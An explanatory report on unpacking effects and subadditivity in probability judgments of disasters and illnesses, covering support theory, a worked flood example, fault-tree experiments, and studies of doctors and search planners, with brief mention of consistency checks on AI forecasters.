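# Unpacking effects and subadditivity in judged probabilities of disasters

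## What does it mean for a description to change a probability?

People often give an event a higher probability when its description lists the ways it could happen. They may give one figure for "a flood" and a larger one for "a flood from a river, a storm surge, a dam failure or another cause", though both phrases cover the same events. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. In a related pattern, subadditivity, people judge the cases one at a time and their figures often add up to more than the figure they give for the whole. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, point to examples among physicians and options traders, so experts show the pattern too. The main account of both effects, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994), is based on the proposal that people attach probabilities to descriptions of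 events. Probability theory attaches them to the events themselves, which is why these effects count as errors.

### The rules

In probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of rolling a total of ten with a pair of dice. Three of the thirty-six equally likely throws total ten (a six and a four, a four and a six, and two fives), so the probability is 3/36, or about 8%. The description "a double five, or a six with a four" covers the same three throws, so it must be given the same probability. The set of possibilities that a description covers is called its extension, and extensionality is the requirement that descriptions with the same extension get the same probability.

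Giving different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event is a logical error only if the person judging can tell that the event is the same. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that "the Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" can describe the same election result. A voter who does not know which party holds the office could logically give them different probabilities. The descriptions in this literature mostly avoid that problem, because anyone who understands the words can work out that they describe the same event.

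Most of this section relies on three further rules. One is the addition rule. If two cases cannot both hold, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The rule applies even though there is only one man and no long run of trials.

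The complement rule follows from it. The probabilities of an event and its complement (everything else that could happen) sum to 1, because exactly one of them must occur. Koehler and colleagues told their participants, who were guessing a student's major, that giving one major a 35% chance in effect means giving all the others combined a 65% chance.

The last rule, the conjunction rule, is that "A and B" cannot be more probable than B alone, because B is true in every case where both are true. This holds whether or not A and B are related.

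A person can follow the complement rule and still break the addition rule. Suppose someone judging the cause of a town's next flood gives 50% to the river, 40% to a storm surge and 30% to anything else, accepting each time that the remainder goes to the other causes. Each answer satisfies the complement rule, but the three add up to 120%. *Support Theory* reports that human judgments tend to be complementary when there are two possibilities and subadditive when there are more. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests AI models against the same rules, reports a similar pattern in a model called Jev, with a violation of 0.064 for two hypotheses and 0.141 for three.

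Tversky and Kahneman stress that, except in cases such as dice and random samples, probability theory only restricts how a person's probabilities relate to one another, not what each one should be. If two residents know different things about the local dam, one can give a flood a 5% chance and the other 50% without either breaking a rule.

### One flood, seven questions

To illustrate the rules, we can invent a port at the mouth of a river, with a dam upstream. A researcher wants to know how likely residents think it is that a flood will cover the main square in the next ten years. The researcher randomly divides the residents into seven groups and asks each group one question. Only the first such flood counts, and it is classified by its main cause.

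| What the group judges | Average answer |
|---|---|
| A flood | 10% |
| A flood from a river, a storm surge, a dam failure or another cause | 16% |
| A flood from a river | 9% |
| A flood from a storm surge | 6% |
| A flood from a dam failure | 3% |
| A flood from another cause | 4% |
| A flood caused by an earthquake | 12% |

The first two rows describe the same event. "A flood" is a packed description, which names the event without listing the ways it could happen. The second row gives an unpacked description, which lists some or all of those ways. By extensionality the two figures should be equal, so the rise from 10% to 16% is an unpacking effect. A fall to 7% would also be an unpacking effect, because it would break the same rule. Without the words "or another cause", the second description would leave out burst water mains and tsunamis, and it would name a narrower event whose probability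 could properly be lower.

The four causes form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every way a flood could happen. By the addition rule, their probabilities should sum to the probability of a flood. The judged probabilities of the causes sum to 22%, but the flood as a whole was judged 10% likely. This is called subadditivity because the whole is judged less probable than the sum of its parts. If the parts had summed to 8%, the whole would have been judged more probable than their sum, which is superadditivity.

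The researcher asks about first floods and main causes to prevent overlap. If a river flood and a storm surge could both count within the decade, the parts should add up to more than the probability of at least one flood, because the sum would count any decade with both floods twice. This excess is small when the probabilities are small. If the four causes in the table were independent, the probability of at least one flood would be about 20.3%, so overlap could account for less than two of the twelve percentage points between 10% and 22%. Overlap could account for much more if the parts were 60% or 70%, so published risk estimates need checking for overlap before anyone calls them subadditive.

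The gap of twelve points also has two stages. Listing the causes within one question raised the figure from 10% to 16%, and asking about each cause separately raised the total to 22%. Brenner and Koehler call the first kind of gap implicit subadditivity and the second explicit subadditivity, though they define both for the strength of evidence people see in a description rather than for probabilities directly. A study that collects only the figures for the whole and for the parts cannot separate the two. In this report, "subadditivity" on its own refers to the difference between the figure for the whole and the sum of the figures for its separately judged parts, and "unpacking effect" refers to the difference between the figures for a single event under two descriptions.

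A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so the probability in the last row should not exceed the one in the first. Answering 12% for the earthquake flood and 10% for any flood breaks the conjunction rule and is called a conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman, who tested a similar pair of disaster scenarios, use that term for violations found between groups and "conjunction fallacy" for violations by one person comparing the two events directly; here "conjunction error" covers both. The list of causes in the second row does not change the event, so it should not change the probability. Adding "caused by an earthquake" restricts the event to some floods, so the probability should not rise, and it should fall a lot because most floods have nothing to do with earthquakes.

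One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows violations of both extensionality and the conjunction rule. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and rated a statement about her on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). Different people rated different statements. "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3. The statement that she is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, though it covers exactly the same possibilities. The statement that she is a bank teller and an active feminist averaged 4.5, though it covers fewer. The ratings are not probabilities and should not be added, but their order is enough to show both violations.

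### Why different people answer each version

With its seven groups, the flood example is a between-subjects comparison, in which different, randomly assigned people answer each version of a question. Most tests of these effects use this design. Asking the same person every version tends to change the judgments being measured. People who see "a flood" and "a flood from a river, a storm surge, a dam failure or another cause" on one page may notice that the two probabilities must be equal and adjust their answers to match. *On the study of statistical intuitions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) reports a case of this with the Linda problem. Among psychology graduate students, 50% made the conjunction error when choosing between only the two critical statements, compared with more than 80% when the same statements were in a list of eight.

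Kahneman and Tversky warn that side-by-side questions can also induce the effect being tested. They cite work by Baruch Fischhoff and Maya Bar-Hillel in which respondents took account of an irrelevant statistic when it was the only thing that differed between problems. People tend to assume that whatever an experimenter varies must matter.

Some researchers avoid this by spreading the questions out. Koehler and colleagues had each of 115 participants judge the probability of all four possible majors for students who had taken a given course. They mixed up the questions and changed the student's name from one major to the next, so that participants would not be prompted to make their four answers sum to 100%. Only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

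In a between-subjects design, the only evidence is a difference between groups, so no single person has contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky accept that a pattern of judgments can be obviously wrong even though no particular judgment in it is an error. The choice of average also matters. If every resident's own beliefs obey the addition rule, the means will add up too, apart from chance differences between the groups, but the medians may not. For example, three people might hold beliefs about the probabilities of two non-overlapping causes and the whole. The first believes 10%, 10% and 20%; the second 10%, 0% and 10%; the third 0%, 10% and 10%. Each person is consistent, but all three medians are 10%, which looks like subadditivity.

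A harder problem is that a question can itself be evidence. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer in which witnesses gave a higher speed for a car when asked how fast it was going when it "smashed" another car than when it "hit" one. A listener who assumes that the questioner is sincere and informed can reasonably take "smashed" as a sign of speed. A resident who hears a researcher mention dam failure might likewise conclude that somebody has doubts about the dam. Extensionality requires people to give the same probability only if they have the same evidence. This seems more likely to explain an unpacking effect when the list includes an obscure cause that respondents would never have thought of than when it includes an obvious one, such as rivers. Kahneman and Tversky caution against relying too heavily on this explanation, because people's estimates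 also move towards numbers that they know to be random, which carry no information.

### Which figure is wrong

The answers of 10% and 16% cannot both be right, but the rules don't determine which is better. Residents who heard only "a flood" may have forgotten about storm surges, which would make 16% the better answer. Or the list may have made remote causes seem more likely than they are, which would make 10% better. Both could be far off if the evidence supports 40%. A group that gave 50% to the whole and a total of 50% to the parts would be consistent and pass every test above, but might still be badly mistaken.

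*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the same point about AI systems whose answers nobody can yet grade. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure was lower, at least one of the two was wrong, though no one could say in advance which. Such a check is useful because it can be done without knowing the outcome.

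The size of a violation sets a minimum on the error. If two figures for one event lie six points apart, at least one of them is three or more points from the correct value. The five figures for the four causes and the whole have a total discrepancy of twelve points, so at least one is off by 2.4 points or more. These are weak guarantees, and small mismatches may mean nothing, because people round their answers and might give a slightly different figure tomorrow. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) therefore treats a forecast as a frequency observed over n trials, with variance p(1−p)/n, and counts a violation only when it exceeds what such noise would produce. On that model, a figure of 10% based on a hundred notional trials has a standard deviation of three points, so the two-point gap between a flood and an earthquake flood would be weak evidence of inconsistency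 by itself.

A town can find out roughly which estimate of its flood risk is better by looking up how often its square has flooded. Human extinction has no such record. Much of the evidence about it consists of stated judgments, so a shift that comes only from wording can be mistaken for a finding about the risk. The same problem arises for nuclear terrorism, which also lacks a detailed historical record. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) describe estimates of its probability that differ by up to nine orders of magnitude.

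## How does support theory explain the rise?

When a hazard has little or no historical record, engineers often estimate its probability with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. A tree for a salt mine holding radioactive waste, for example, has branches for a meteorite strike, accidental drilling and volcanic activity. Whoever draws the tree has to decide which branches to include. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches, using a more familiar failure, a car that will not start.

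### The missing branches

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*. Three groups of college students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed at least a minute by a starting failure were delayed by the problems in each branch of a diagram. Their answers had to sum to 100. The full diagram had six named branches, each listing specific faults, and a seventh called "all other problems". The other two diagrams each lacked three of the named branches. All the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

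| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
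| Correct share for "all other problems", given the full-tree answers | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

If students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' full share to "all other problems". In the middle column that share was 39 percentage points, but only about 6 moved there. In the right-hand column about 15 of 53 points did. The rest went to the branches still on the page.

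If the students in the middle column had completely neglected the missing branches and scaled up the remaining ones in proportion, they would have given 43.2% to the battery and 12.8% to "all other problems". They actually gave 43.2% and 14.0%. The students in the right-hand column did a little better, giving 22.7% to "all other problems" where complete neglect would have produced 16.7%. Both groups were still far from the correct share.

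Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to "all other problems". Those who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief gave it 21.5%, when the correct share was 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students, though these figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so this difference is uncertain, but it agrees with an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased by pruning, though they also failed to adjust completely.

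Because the answers had to sum to 100, these figures show only how people divide a fixed total, not whether a fuller tree makes the failure itself seem more likely. The same researchers tested that in a second study, and people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full one did. This is close to the unpacking effect in the flood example.

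### Support belongs to descriptions

Tversky and Koehler designed support theory to accommodate findings like these. In their theory, a person judging a probability weighs one hypothesis against another, and a hypothesis is a description of an event. The focal hypothesis is the possibility whose probability the person has to judge. The alternative hypothesis is everything the person weighs it against. Each has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence the person sees for it as described. If exactly one of the two must hold, the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

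P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression. In an example from Koehler and colleagues, someone judges that Jim is an engineering major because his personality fits the stereotype. For hazards, support probably depends a great deal on how easily people remember examples. Slovic and colleagues list lay estimates of how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from floods, which make the news. The average estimate was 736 a year, and the actual number was about 205. They underestimated deaths from diabetes, which usually don't make the news. The average estimate was under 1,500 a year, and the actual number was about 39,000.

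Only the ratio between the two supports affects the answer, so the units are arbitrary. Supports of 2 and 38 give the same 5% as supports of 20 and 380. The formula also guarantees that the answers for an event and its complement sum to 1, because the two fractions have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it.

When people judge the probability of each side winning a two-way contest, the two answers typically sum to 100%, though Brenner and Koehler cite some studies with different results. They use this pattern to argue against a simpler explanation of subadditivity, that people favour whatever possibility they are judging. If that were the only cause, people would overrate both sides of the contest, and the two answers would sum to more than 100%.

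So far nothing in the theory produces an unpacking effect. That comes from a further assumption about how the support for a packed description relates to the support for its cases:

s(a flood) ≤ s(a flood from a river, a storm surge or another cause) ≤ s(a flood from a river) + s(a flood from a storm surge) + s(a flood from another cause)

The inequality on the left means that listing the causes can increase support, though the event stays the same. The inequality on the right means that support can increase further when people judge the causes separately. If s were a probability, both sides would have to be equal in each case. But support measures how strong the evidence seems, and Tversky and Koehler propose that it depends on the wording.

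### Why a list would add support

Koehler and colleagues offer two reasons why listing cases could increase support. A list may remind people of cases they would have overlooked, or make cases they already knew about more salient. For example, a resident of the port who hears only "a flood" may never think of the dam. Another resident may know about the dam but give it little weight until somebody names it.

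The fault-tree results suggest that ignorance of the cases cannot be the whole explanation. Students who saw no battery branch gave "all other problems" 22.7%, less than the 26.4% that students who saw the full tree gave the battery alone. Most drivers know that a car with a flat battery won't start, so the first group probably had the knowledge and didn't use it. The experiment cannot show whether they didn't think of the battery or thought of it but gave it too little weight. The smaller error among people with more knowledge doesn't show which happened either, since an expert might both remember more cases and take them more seriously.

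Koehler and colleagues infer that people seem to form a single overall impression of a packed description rather than assess its cases and add them up. A study of 46 Stanford students gives some evidence about what that impression contains. The students rated how closely pairs of academic fields are related, from 0 to 10. Their ratings of French literature's relation to economics, political science, psychology and sociology averaged 2.8, with sociology highest at 3.5. They rated its relation to "the social sciences as a whole" at 3.4, as if they had thought of sociology and answered for that. Modern physics showed the same pattern, but for statistics the rating for the social sciences as a whole was close to the average for the four fields. If people often judge a category by its best-fitting member, the support for the category will usually be less than the total support for its members.

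### A flood in numbers

The table illustrates the theory with invented support values for the port from the earlier example. Suppose that a resident's support for "no flood" in the next ten years is 38 in each of the first six rows.

| What the resident judges | Support for it | Support for "no flood" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood | 2 | 38 | 5.0% |
| A flood from a river, a storm surge or another cause | 3.5 | 38 | 8.4% |
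| A flood from a river | 2 | 38 | 5.0% |
| A flood from a storm surge | 1.5 | 38 | 3.8% |
| A flood from another cause | 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Sum of the three causes | | | 11.4% |
| A flood, with "no flood" unpacked | 2 | 57 | 3.4% |

This resident hears "a flood" and thinks only of the river, so "a flood" and "a flood from a river" both have support of 2. Listing the causes raises the support to 3.5 and the judged probability from 5% to 8.4%, an unpacking effect of 3.4 points. If the resident judges the causes one at a time, their probabilities sum to 11.4%. That sum is 6.4 points higher than the 5% for "a flood", so the judgments are subadditive.

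The example simplifies the alternative hypothesis. A person should weigh a river flood against "no flood, or a flood from some other cause", but the table leaves out the support for floods from other causes. Including all of that support would make each denominator 42.5, and the three answers would then sum to 10.6%. The correction is small because floods of every kind are rare in this example. It would matter much more if people were judging which cause explained something that had already happened.

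Unpacking the alternative instead lowers the judged probability of the disaster. A question might describe "no flood" as ten years in which the river stays low, the river rises but stays within its banks, or a storm surge comes but the sea wall holds. If this raises the support for "no flood" from 38 to 57, the figure for "a flood" falls from 5% to 3.4%, though the description of the flood hasn't changed. If both sides are unpacked, with supports of 3.5 for "a flood" and 57 for "no flood", the figure is 5.8%, close to the original 5%. So a question that lists many ways for a disaster to happen but describes the alternative only as "or not" should produce a higher figure than one that describes both sides in the same detail.

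The effect is also proportionally larger for rare events. The list increased the support for a flood by 75%, and the judged probability rose by more than two-thirds. If the flood had started at 50%, with support of 38 for both a flood and no flood, the same 75% increase would have raised the probability to about 64%, a rise of roughly a quarter.

### Deaths from natural causes

Tversky and Koehler tested the theory with causes of death in the United States. Participants judged the probability of death from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22% and from other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. Other participants judged the probability of death from natural causes at 58%.

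The 15-point gap measures subadditivity, not an unpacking effect, because nobody judged a single question that listed all three causes. Support theory allows for two sources of the gap. The phrase "natural causes" may have less support than the diseases it covers. Also, a person judging cancer weighs it against all other ways of dying grouped together, and heart attacks lose support when they are part of that group. Each of the three answers could therefore be too high relative to the others.

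Both totals seem to have been too low. In the mortality figures that Slovic and colleagues print, disease accounts for about 92% of all deaths from disease, accident, homicide and suicide. Those figures are from an earlier period, but they suggest that the 58% judged for the packed description was a worse underestimate than the 73% for the unpacked one.

*Support Theory* reports that subadditivity is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. For causes of death, people judging frequencies estimate what share of all deaths cancer causes, rather than how likely it is that one death was due to cancer. Perhaps thinking about many deaths leads people to sort them into groups, and makes it easier to see that the groups have to fit inside the total. But people can still overlook missing cases when asked for frequencies. The fault-tree question was about frequencies,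 "for every 100 times", and the students still overlooked most of what the diagram left out.

Another possibility is that participants take the question as a hint. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The researchers did not choose the digit, and it carried no information about families, but the estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

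This is good evidence that subadditivity doesn't depend on hints. But each participant judged only one number of children, so the evidence is weaker for lists within a single question, which could still work as hints.

### Repacking and anchoring

In the 1994 version of the theory, the support for a list equaled the sum of the supports for its members. The list in the flood example would have had support of 4.5, and the resident would have judged it 10.6% likely. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) found that a list can have less support than that sum, which is why the inequality has a "less than or equal to" sign on the right as well as on the left.

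They suggested two ways this could happen. In repacking, a person who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may notice that this just means homicide and judge that instead, so the list has little more support than the packed description. This should be most likely when the listed cases obviously make up a familiar category. In anchoring, a person starts from one case and adjusts for the rest, but not by enough. Our resident might start with the river's support of 2 and add 1.5 for the storm surge and the other causes together, when judging those separately would have given them 2.5.

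The revised theory fits two other results in *Fault Trees*. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects on people's perceptions. People saw a branch as more important when it was presented as two separate branches. In that study, giving a case its own line seems to have mattered more than describing it in more detail. A survey that asks for a separate figure for each cause of a disaster could therefore produce a much higher total than one that lists the same causes and asks for a single figure.

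### More evidence, larger totals

New evidence can also change the size of the effect. Suppose investigators are considering four possible causes of a flood. They find that the river was high, the sea wall was cracked, the dam was leaking and a water main was corroded. Each discovery makes one cause look more plausible. But exactly one of the four was the main cause, so their probabilities must still sum to 100%. Evidence that strengthens the case for all four equally should leave every probability unchanged.

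Support doesn't have this limit, since the evidence for all four causes can seem stronger at once. Koehler and colleagues found that when this happens, the judged probabilities tend to rise together and their total moves further above 100%. They call this the enhancement effect.

Their explanation concerns the residual, meaning everything other than the possibility under judgment. When people judge whether the dam caused the flood, the residual is "not the dam", and it packs the other three causes together. Its support is some fraction w of the total support that those three would have if people judged them separately. With w at 1 nothing is lost, and with w at 0.5 half the support disappears. Koehler and colleagues proposed that w falls as the support for the focal hypothesis rises:

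w = 1 − β × s(focal hypothesis), where β is greater than 0

In this explanation, people who have strong evidence for one cause spend less effort on the others. If there is substantial evidence that the dam was the cause, an investigator may consider only whether it was. If that evidence is weak, the investigator is more likely to consider the river, the sea wall and the water main one by one.

For example, if β is 0.1 and each of the four causes has support of 2, then w is 0.8 and each cause has a judged probability of 2 / (2 + 0.8 × 6), or about 29%. The four sum to about 118%. If the support for every cause doubles to 4, w falls to 0.6, each judged probability rises to about 36%, and the total rises to about 143%. If w had stayed at 0.8, doubling every support would not have changed the judged probabilities.

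Koehler and colleagues tested the prediction in their experiment on students' majors, using four courses as evidence. Participants knew that each student was majoring in one of four social sciences. Students who rated how closely each course was related to these subjects gave statistics and Western civilization averages of about 7.3 and 6.5 out of 10, and French literature and modern physics averages of 2.8 and 2.0. The judged probabilities of the four majors had a higher total for statistics and Western civilization than for the other two courses, as the theory predicts. A course that suits social scientists in general gave participants no reason to raise the total, because they already knew that the student was a social scientist.

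Brenner and Koehler report another experiment, in which participants read about a murder with five suspects. The judged probabilities of guilt added up to more when the description implicated every suspect more strongly. This seems the closest parallel to an accident inquiry, where each team of specialists may find something wrong with its own part of the system.

These results also count against some other theories in which probabilities need not add up to 100%. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, for example, a person can withhold belief when the evidence is thin, so the figures for the parts can sum to less than 100% but not more. Nearly all the participants in the majors experiment had totals above 100%. But Shafer was concerned with the logic of evidence, so the result shows only that his theory doesn't describe how these people judged.

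### How much the theory leaves open

Support theory explains every answer by an unseen quantity called support. If researchers work out the supports from the same probabilities that they are supposed to explain, a good fit may not mean much. Koehler and colleagues therefore collected separate ratings. In the majors experiment, the people who rated how closely the fields were related never judged a probability. For the murders, the researchers used ratings of how suspicious each suspect seemed. The formula for w fitted the probabilities well in all five experiments. The researchers acknowledge that people asked directly how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis may simply answer with a probability, and that a more specific rating, such as suspiciousness, may not be what people base their probabilities on.

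The theory also doesn't specify the size of w, and different members of a residual may lose different amounts of support. Brenner and Koehler give each member its own weight. In an election, for example, a voter judging the incumbent's chances may think only about the reasons the incumbent could lose, and hardly consider the individual challengers. When judging a weak challenger, the same voter is more likely to think about each of the stronger candidates. Brenner and Koehler's model accounted for nearly all the variation in the judgments from four experiments, but they point out that its rules for the weights don't follow from the core assumptions of support theory.

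The left-hand inequality is easier to test. If a list never has less support than the packed description it replaces, unpacking the focal hypothesis alone should never lower its judged probability. Koehler and colleagues write only that this "generally" holds, and later experimenters found lists that lower the probability.

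## How large is the effect for illness, terrorism and other hazards?

Support theory predicts the usual direction of these effects but not their size, so researchers have to measure it for each hazard. A simple measure is the estimate for the unpacked description, or the sum of the estimates for the parts, divided by the estimate for the whole. This ratio is about 1.26 in Tversky and Koehler's causes-of-death study. Experiments with doctors and search planners have produced ratios from about 1 to nearly 4. Much of that spread seems to come from how researchers asked the question rather than from the hazard.

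### A missing diagnosis

Doctors can overlook possible illnesses when diagnosing a patient. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this with 59 house officers (doctors in hospital training) at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old actress who had come to the emergency department after 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Her last period had been four weeks earlier. The researchers told the doctors that she had only one condition, so the probabilities they gave for the possible diagnoses should add up to 100%.

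Half the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. Those three diagnoses and "none of the above" in the long list together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" in the short list. Doctors with the short list gave these possibilities 50%, while those with the long list gave them a total of 69%, 1.38 times as much.

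Redelmeier and colleagues call this unpacking, but the doctors with the long list judged each diagnosis separately, so the test compares a whole with the sum of its parts. Every doctor's answers had to total 100%, so the 19 extra points had to come from the two diagnoses on both lists. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, which implies that ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to 15%, perhaps because doctors learn not to dismiss a condition that can quickly become fatal.

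Part of the rise may come from the layout of the lists. People who are unsure lean towards equal probabilities for whatever cases a question lists, which is called partition dependence. The disputed possibilities took up one of the three lines in the short list and four of the six in the long list, so equal shares would have given them 33% and 67%. The doctors gave them 50% and 69%, so they did more than divide the total evenly.

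*Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar test with three patients, again with short and long lists of diagnoses. Here the totals were allowed to exceed 100%, and they did so for every patient and both lists, whether participants answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that combined them. The totals were higher with the long list. The published test statistics imply that list length accounted for 26%, 33% and 38% of the variation between participants, after allowing for the answer scale, which are large effects by the usual standards of psychology.

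### One heart attack, four outcomes

Doctors often consider a single possibility, such as whether a patient will leave hospital alive, without a list of the alternatives. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. He had been in pain for four hours and was diagnosed with a heart attack, with no signs of complications. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. The average judgment was 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years.

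Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the four average probabilities should sum to 100%, but they summed to 164%. The whole is certain, so nobody had to judge it, and the ratio of the sum to the whole is 1.64. The estimate is imprecise because only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 134%. The averages for the two longest survival times alone sum to 124%. Scaling all four averages down proportionally to sum to 100% lowers the chance of dying in hospital from 14% to about 9% and the chance of living more than ten years from 69% to about 42%.

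All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, whereas in the causes-of-death study even the total for the parts was probably too low.

Forgetting can't easily explain the physicians' answers. A doctor may overlook a kidney infection, but is unlikely to overlook the possibility that a patient lives for another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that the question drew attention to one period of the patient's future and left the rest vague. They had told the physicians that other doctors were judging other outcomes, so the physicians had less reason to treat the choice of question as a hint.

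The researchers then gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99% (confidence interval 94% to 104%). So a tendency to overrate whatever outcome they were asked about can't alone explain the physicians' excess.

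This comparison isn't ideal, because the students and physicians differed in training and country as well as in the number of outcomes. But *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes the same pattern in other experiments, where the excess tends to grow with the number of parts. It is therefore hard to give a typical ratio, since a hazard split into ten causes would probably produce a larger total than the same hazard split into four, even if people thought about it in the same way.

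### Looking for a lost hunter

When someone goes missing in a forest, the police and volunteers planning the search draw a boundary on a map and divide the area inside it into segments. Each planner estimates the probability that the missing person is in each segment, and the probability that the person is in "the rest of the world", meaning anywhere outside the boundary. The team averages these estimates to decide where to look first. Hill (2012) writes in *Cognition in the woods* that the most common reason searches take too long is that the person has left the area and the planners haven't extended the search soon enough.

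Hill tested 32 men at a search-and-rescue conference, all formally trained in search planning, who had planned an average of about 26 searches each. They saw a map of a forest in Nova Scotia and read about a 27-year-old deer hunter who had failed to meet his partner at dusk. The search area covered 29 square kilometres and was bounded mostly by water that would have been very hard to cross. Each planner first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside the area and how likely he was to be outside it. The averages were 80% and 17%, which nearly sum to 100%, as judgments of two complementary possibilities usually do.

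Half the planners then judged the probability of five ways the hunter could have left the area, including a catch-all for any other route. Before seeing these routes, they had given "outside" an average of 19%. Their figures for the five routes summed to 72%, 3.8 times their original estimate. The other planners judged the five segments inside the area. They had given "inside" 82% at first, and their figures for the segments summed to 107%, 1.3 times as much. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than the whole.

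The ratio of 3.8 is much higher than any in the medical experiments, and part of it may be due to a misunderstanding. Hill asked for the probability that the hunter "left the search area near Location A", and likewise for the other places. Some planners may have instead estimated how likely he was to have gone that way if he left at all. Those estimates should sum to 100%, however unlikely it is that he left. The totals varied widely (average 72%, standard deviation 58 points), as one would expect if some planners read the question one way and some the other. The same misreading would have mattered much less for the segments, because planners already thought the hunter was probably inside the search area.

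Afterwards, everyone judged "inside" and "outside" again. This is closer to a test of the unpacking effect, because the planners judged the same event before and after thinking about its parts. It still isn't quite such a test, because the wording of the question didn't change. The planners who had considered the exits raised their figure for "outside" from 19% to 22%, a ratio of 1.16. (Hill's text differs slightly from the table and puts this rise at over four points.) Those who had considered the segments lowered their figure for "outside" from 16% to 14% and raised their figure for "inside" from 81% to 85%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but small compared with the 53 points between the whole and the sum of its parts.

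This difference would matter in a real search. Suppose crews search the whole area, with an 80% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. If they find nothing, the rule planners use to update their figures raises an initial 19% for "outside" to about 54%, an initial 22% to about 59%, and an initial 72% to about 93%. Thinking about the exits and then judging the whole again would hardly change the plan, but using the sum of the separate figures would send the crews elsewhere from the start.

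People also differ widely in how much their estimates shift. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their figure for a possibility after considering its parts. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* found similar differences in six experiments on the opposite effect, in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning several pathways to it and the probability of each. Part of the average fall came from a small share of participants who gave very low answers.

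### Scans, insurance and train journeys

Unpacking can change decisions as well as stated probabilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a CAT scan of the head for a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and a headache. She was taking steroids for lupus, a disease of the immune system. Each student read one of two versions of the case, both of which said that many diagnoses were possible. The short version named only sinusitis, which doesn't normally call for a scan. The long version also named four serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long version, a ratio of 1.6.

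This is the only one of the paper's four experiments that describes the same possibilities in more detail without asking for a separate figure for each. But the percentages are shares of students, not probabilities. Some students may have ordered a scan rather than waited because they judged a brain infection only slightly more likely. They may also have treated the list as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that hints can't fully explain their results, but their evidence comes from the heart attack case and from experiments outside medicine.

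What people would pay for insurance is another indirect measure. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) describe a 1993 result, from a team that included Kunreuther, in which people would pay more for flight insurance covering terrorism than for flight insurance covering "any reason", even though the second policy also covers terrorism. This compares a narrower event with a broader one, as does comparing a flood caused by an earthquake with a flood from any cause.

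Tversky and Koehler cite a result from the same experiments that is closer to an unpacking effect. People would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering "any reason". The "any reason" policy is slightly broader because it would also cover, for example, a stay for childbirth. If payments followed probabilities, people would have paid at least as much for it.

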